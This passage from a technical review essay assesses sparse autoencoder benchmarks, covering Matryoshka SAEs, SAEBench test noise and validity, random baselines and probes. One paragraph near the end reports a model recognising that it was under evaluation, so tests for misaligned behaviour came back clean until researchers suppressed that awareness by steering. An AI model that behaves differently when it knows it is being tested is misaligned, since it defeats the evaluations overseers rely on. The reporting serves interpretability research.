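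Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations less accurately for the same reason. A Matryoshka SAE uses two latents on a pig token where an ordinary SAE can use one, so at a fixed L0 it has fewer left for everything else. At an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues' SAE explained 70% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's activations, compared with 72% for BatchTopK. But its absorption score was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK (lower is better), and it needed an average of one latent per first letter, while BatchTopK needed three. At higher L0 values, the language model predicted text about equally well with either reconstruction. The Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer to train.

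Google DeepMind has since used a version of the Matryoshka loss to train Gemma Scope 2, its SAEs for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It explains in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it chose this loss because it reduces absorption. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) confirm in the technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2*, that the SAEs were trained with the Matryoshka method.

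*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee the same features from one training run to the next. The smallest groups of latents are also narrow SAEs themselves, so they should be especially prone to merging correlated features.

### Reconstruction and the recovery of known features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a much larger model than the toy models above, with 16,384 features in a space of 768 dimensions. The features can't all be at right angles, so they overlap slightly, as features in language models do under the superposition hypothesis. About two thirds of them form a hierarchy in which a specific feature can fire only if its parent does, and there are also random correlations between features. On average, 34 features are active at once. The SAEs have 4,096 latents because SAEs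 for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features.

Because the true features are known, the benchmark can directly measure how well an SAE has found them. One measure pairs latents with features one to one and averages the cosine similarity within pairs, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Another treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature and calculates its F1 score. A third, uniqueness, finds the best-matching feature for each latent, then divides the number of different features found by the number of latents.

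Five SAE designs, trained at L0 values from 15 to 45 with five random seeds each, ranked very differently on reconstruction than on feature recovery. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, with a peak F1 of about 0.88, although their reconstruction was poor. SAEBench found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B. Linear probes trained on the 4,096 most frequent features did better than any of the SAEs, with an F1 of 0.974.

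Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction of all the designs but recovered the features poorly. They have no separate encoder, so they pick the latent that best matches the activation, subtract its contribution, and repeat with what is left. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, so that features overlapped more, these SAEs reconstructed better but recovered the features worse, while the other designs reconstructed less well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that Matching Pursuit SAEs exploit accidental overlaps between features, which help to fit the activation but don't correspond to anything the synthetic model represents.

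The pattern mostly held when they varied the correlations, the firing rates and the depth of the hierarchy. But when features varied greatly in strength, the basic SAE's latents matched the true directions best. Matryoshka SAEs also did worse at very low L0, apparently because many of their latents were dead.

### How much of this applies to real models

These synthetic results all assume that features are fixed directions and that an activation is a sum of a few of them. That may be wrong for real models, and there is evidence that some concepts lie on circles instead. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that if SAEs fail even where the assumption holds by construction, they are unlikely to work where it doesn't. This is a good reply to anyone who trusts the frontier, because the usual argument for the frontier depends on the same assumption. But it doesn't show how badly real SAEs are affected,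 because nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated.

The evidence from Gemma largely fills this gap for absorption. The "short" experiment needs only one linear feature, the first letter, and both the probe and the effect on the model's spelling are evidence that it exists. Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs with similar reconstruction also differ greatly in absorption.

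The evidence for mixing is less direct. If many latents contain bits of the same features, their directions should resemble one another, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring the average similarity between all pairs of an SAE's $n$ latents:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(w_i, w_j)|$$

In the 50-feature toy model, this similarity was lowest at the true L0. They then trained BatchTopK SAEs on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B at a range of L0 values. The similarity rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and accuracy on a separate set of more than 100 probing tasks peaked near that L0. Results were similar at layer 12, the layer SAEBench uses.

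Mixing would produce this, but probing accuracy might also fall at low L0 because the SAE drops weak features. The similarity curve for layer 5 is nearly flat over a wide range of L0 above 200, so the measure is better at ruling out an L0 that is too low than at finding the best one. Mixing could also help explain why RAVEL and TPP scores rise with L0. Karvonen and colleagues suggested that sparser SAEs may have to combine several concepts in each latent.

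SAEBench's clear ranking on loss recovered comes from L0 values below 100. If the true L0 at layer 12 is near 200, SAEs in that range have too few active latents and mixing can improve their reconstruction, so the ranking may partly reflect mixing. Most public SAEs also have L0 values below 100. Gemma Scope 2 aims for L0 values between 10 and 150, so it may have reduced absorption but still be prone to mixing, although nobody has established the right L0 for Gemma 3.

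## How far the usefulness tests can be trusted

SAEBench's case against sparsity and reconstruction scores depends on whether its usefulness tests can be trusted. A test could mislead researchers if its score for the same SAE changes from run to run, or if the score is steady but has little to do with whether the latents match real features. Even a steady, accurate test only shows which SAE is best, and a simpler method might do better than all of them.

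Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, checked the usefulness tests for noise and accuracy in the May 2026 audit. It covers automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR, TPP, sparse probing and sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five. It leaves out absorption and unlearning. Chanin helped build the absorption test and regards it as a diagnosis of one failure. Unlearning is left out because it needs chat models.

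### Does a test give the same score twice?

Chanin ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with 65k latents, changing only the random seed, so any spread in the scores must come from the test.

| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Deviation as share of mean | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
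| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.263 | 0.008 | 3.2% | 0.03 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.010 | 39% | 0.04 |
| TPP, 20 latents | 0.045 | 0.016 | 36% | 0.06 |

The last column shows how far apart two SAEs must score, with one run each, before the gap is significant at the 95% level. Take SCR with 10 latents, where the standard deviation is 0.008. The difference between two single runs varies more than either run does, by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. And because 0.008 is itself an estimate from only five runs, the calculation uses a cutoff of 2.78 from the t-distribution instead of the usual 1.96:

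$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times 0.008 \approx 0.031$$

So if one SAE scores 0.174, another would have to score about 0.205 to count as better.

Averaging over several runs lowers the threshold. With $S$ runs of each SAE and a standard deviation of $s$, it becomes

$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\,\sqrt{2/S}$$

where $t$ is again the cutoff from the t-distribution. Three runs each give $2.27s$, or 0.018 in the SCR example, and five runs give $1.46s$, or 0.012. (Chanin's text quotes $1.6s$ and $1.0s$, but these don't follow from the formula and would let too many chance differences through.) All of these thresholds are rough, because the noise differed by up to a factor of two between the four SAEs that Chanin tested this way.

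RAVEL's cause and isolation scores each vary by about 0.02 between runs, but their average varies by only 0.001. A run that scores higher on one must therefore score lower on the other by almost exactly the same amount, so only the average is worth comparing.

SAEBench's main results for SCR and TPP use 20 latents. With that many latents, the smallest reliable difference in TPP is larger than this SAE's whole score, so a single comparison shows very little. Noise is a smaller problem for SCR. If Matryoshka's lead of 30–40% applied to a score of 0.26, the gap would be 0.08 to 0.10, about three times the smallest reliable difference in SCR.

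These figures cover only the noise in the tests. Retraining an SAE from another seed adds more noise, which Chanin measured by training four versions of a Matryoshka SAE three times each. The versions differed only in how many nested groups each training step used. Chanin could confidently tell differences between the versions from chance on seven of 34 scores: four reconstruction measures, sae-probes with one and with five latents, and RAVEL. On SCR with 10 latents and on single-latent sparse probing, a different version scored best in each of the three rounds of training, so a researcher who trained each version once would have picked the "best" one on these tests mostly by luck.

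Chanin also compared four SAEs that differed much more: BatchTopK and Matryoshka, each at L0 values of 50 and 100. For each test, Chanin divided the spread between SAEs by the jitter from one training checkpoint to the next. The reconstruction measures had the highest ratios, up to 14.2 for mean squared error and explained variance. The ratio was between 5.4 and 6.6 for sae-probes, about 3.5 to 3.9 for SCR with up to 20 latents, 2.6 for RAVEL and 1.8 for automated interpretability. Even with a high ratio, mean squared error can rank SAEs in the wrong order, as it did with the toy models above.

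### Does the score track the quality of the latents?

Chanin checked the tests' accuracy on SynthSAEBench, the synthetic model whose true features are known. Chanin built artificial versions of three tests and used 35 SAEs, from five designs at seven L0 values each. In the TPP version, for example, four sibling features replace the professions. Chanin then calculated the rank correlation between each test's scores and how closely the SAEs' latents matched the true features.

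Sparse probing did well. For detecting a single feature, the correlation was 0.70 with one latent and 0.76 with four. It fell to 0.49 with 16, partly because nearly every SAE then scored above 0.99, which left no room to distinguish between them.

TPP scores with 10 latents had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how well an SAE had recovered the features. As a control, Chanin ran TPP on features that were probably too rare for the SAEs to have learned. Scores on these features should not correlate with SAE quality, but the correlation was 0.42.

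SCR with 10 latents had a higher correlation, 0.65. But a perfect SAE that Chanin built directly from the true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. On variants of the synthetic model, SCR's correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, though each figure comes from only five trained SAEs.

When 500 latents were zeroed, SCR's correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to get lower scores. This is weaker evidence against SAEBench than it seems, because zeroing 500 latents removes an eighth of a synthetic SAE but less than 1% of one with 65k latents. Karvonen and colleagues had also found that their rankings no longer held at 500. They based their conclusions on results with 20 latents, where SCR's correlation in the audit was still positive.

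Chanin's other evidence against SCR and TPP comes from training four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. With 500 latents, both scores fell during training for all four SAEs. With 10 latents, TPP rose for all four, while SCR fell for the two BatchTopK SAEs. Chanin takes a falling score as a clear sign of a bad test, because training should make an SAE better.

I would give this argument less weight than the synthetic results. As the last section described, an SAE can improve reconstruction at a given sparsity by absorbing or mixing features. Training improves reconstruction in this sense, so scores on a test that measured disentanglement correctly might fall during training. SCR scores with 10 latents fell for both BatchTopK SAEs but not for the Matryoshka ones, which is roughly what growing absorption would produce. The perfect SAE's poor ranking is harder to explain without faulting the test.

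Chanin also damaged a real SAE by shuffling its decoder, so that each latent kept its firing pattern but got another latent's direction. The shuffled SAE is useless for editing or steering, but its scores on sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability hardly changed, because these tests depend only on when latents fire. RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29. SCR and TPP, the two tests that did worst on accuracy, fell to about zero, so they can detect a fault that the steadier probing tests can't.

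An SAE with random weights and the same L0 failed all six tests, but some of its scores still looked reasonable. It scored 0.74 on sparse probing with five latents, compared with 0.86 for the trained SAE. On automated interpretability it scored 0.69, which is close to what a judge would get by always predicting that a latent won't fire.

Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a copy of it with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. The SAEs for the real model did much better on sparse probing and SCR, but those for the random copy got higher TPP scores. Karvonen and colleagues explain that TPP measures changes in probe accuracy within one model, and that the random model's probes started from a much lower accuracy, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable. This is a good reason not to compare them, but it doesn't explain why the random model's scores were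 higher. A probe that starts with lower accuracy has less accuracy to lose, which should make a high TPP score harder to reach.

In the audit, Chanin could not check automated interpretability or RAVEL against known features, because both tests need real language. The comparisons during training use only one language model, and how far the accuracy results apply to real models depends on how closely one family of synthetic models resembles them.

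### What this does to SAEBench's finding

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. These are two of the three SAEBench tests on which wider Gemma Scope SAEs did worse. Without them, only the absorption test supports that result, and nobody has audited the absorption test in the same way.

Matryoshka's advantage is better supported, because RAVEL gives consistent scores and detects when a decoder has been shuffled. Sparse probing adds little evidence here. It tracks known features, but the SAEs' scores fell in a narrow range, and the single-latent version that SAEBench reports needs a difference of 0.035 to tell two SAEs apart from one run each.

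Experiments on synthetic models also provide evidence that doesn't depend on these tests. In the original SynthSAEBench experiments, Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true features best despite their poor reconstruction. But Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained four designs on the same synthetic model and got nearly the opposite result. At an L0 of 20, the designs ranked in the same order on reconstruction and feature recovery, with TopK first, followed by JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka.

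The two papers measured recovery differently. Korznikov and colleagues used the average similarity between true features and their closest latents, while the earlier result for Matryoshka concerned how accurately latents fire. This may explain some of the disagreement, but I don't think anyone has resolved it. Until someone does, the evidence for Matryoshka from synthetic data is weaker than it looked.

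Korznikov and colleagues found that designs with similar reconstruction scores recovered very different shares of the true features in their own, simpler synthetic model. Its features fired independently, some much more often than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, mostly the most frequent ones.

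### Do SAEs beat random baselines?

Korznikov and colleagues also asked how much of an SAE's score comes from what it has learned. On Gemma-2-2B, they trained SAEs in which either the encoder's or the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values. In a third version the decoder's directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. These are the results for BatchTopK at layer 12, with an L0 of 160:

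| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, 1 latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder nearly fixed | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

According to the paper's abstract, the baselines match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. But each baseline figure is the best score that any baseline got on that test. No single baseline in the table matches the trained SAE on every test. The one that ties on RAVEL is well behind on probing, and the closest one on probing is far behind on RAVEL.

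The most successful baseline is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that one of its latents has practically no chance of reaching a cosine similarity of 0.8 with any particular feature. But it can reach 0.6 with any feature, because a direction with a component of 0.8 along its starting point still has a component of 0.6 that training can point toward that feature ($0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$). Two random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning.

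Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. They explained more variance in all 30. Training usually improves the usefulness scores, but often by only a few points. A single-latent probing score of 0.70 is weak evidence that an SAE has found real concepts, because an SAE with random decoder directions scores almost the same. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

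Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs in general. They suggest that anyone proposing a new design train the three baselines alongside it and report the difference in scores on each test.

### Do SAEs beat simple supervised methods?

Researchers who already have labelled examples of a concept have easier options than an SAE. They can train a linear probe to detect the concept directly from the model's activations. To steer the model, they can subtract the average activation on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it, then add the difference to the model's activations.

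These simple methods have mostly outperformed SAEs, including in three comparisons from 2025 that Chanin cites. Kantamneni and colleagues, whose datasets sae-probes uses, found that probes on SAE latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression, including when data was scarce, when some labels were wrong and when the test data differed from the training data. In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues found that SAEs were worse for steering than prompting or the difference between averages. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then reported similarly negative results on a safety-related probing task.

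SAEBench itself compares SAEs with a supervised method on RAVEL. The supervised method, which finds its own directions, scored 0.87, while the Gemma Scope SAE in Chanin's audit scored 0.71. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baselines beat SAEs on several of their tasks, and kept those tasks so that the benchmark would cover diverse criteria.

Steering results depend heavily on which latents researchers use. Wang and colleagues roughly doubled their steering scores by selecting latents, so a comparison that uses poorly chosen latents will underrate SAEs. But doubling a low score doesn't by itself make SAEs better than prompting.

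A stronger reply is that SAEs are for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says SAEs were "actually pretty great" at suggesting unexpected explanations of what a model is doing, but lost to linear probes and steering vectors when researchers already knew the concept they wanted. Nanda leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team and is another co-author of SAEBench.

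If this is right, most of SAEBench's metrics test SAEs where they are least needed. Sparse probing, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and absorption all start from already labelled concepts, and the same labels could be used to train a probe. Automated interpretability is the exception because it samples latents without targeting a particular concept, but it doesn't measure whether people learn anything new about the model from a latent.

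### Measuring progress on tasks

Nanda's team spent most of 2024 on SAEs. They worked on improving reconstruction for the first half of the year, and Nanda doesn't think they learned much from it. They made faster progress once they began asking what they could do with SAEs.

Nanda now recommends starting from a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then choosing a "proxy task" that researchers can attempt on today's models and that tracks progress towards the goal. Unlike improving a proxy metric such as reconstruction, succeeding at a proxy task means having done something with the model. Researchers can also try any method on the task, so they find out early if a simpler one works.

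The talk's main example is an evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour found none, but the model had recognised that it was being tested. While the model ran, Anthropic's researchers subtracted the difference in activations between prompts about being in a test and prompts about talking to a real user. This seemed to stop the model from treating the situation as a test, which made the evaluation informative again. They did this without an SAE or a detailed account of how the model works.

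Some researchers worry that this approach discourages open-ended work, whose uses may only become clear much later. Nanda agrees that curiosity can be very productive, but thinks researchers can easily fool themselves. As a compromise, the team explores freely for about two weeks, then looks for a task that shows whether they have found something true and useful. If they can't find one, they try another approach or move on. But two weeks is short for a new training method, and this rule could end some good projects early.

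Researchers can also over-optimise a proxy task, as they did with reconstruction. If SAE designers all tuned their methods on SAEBench's absorption test, they might produce SAEs that represent first letters cleanly but still absorb most other concepts, because the test covers only spelling. Nanda's advice to pick tasks that track a larger goal helps at the start of a project, but researchers can't use it to detect when a task has stopped tracking that goal. Checks like Chanin's can help where a right answer exists. If a perfect SAE scores badly or a shuffled one scores well, the test is flawed. Such checks are much harder to run on a task used as a proxy for how future models will behave.
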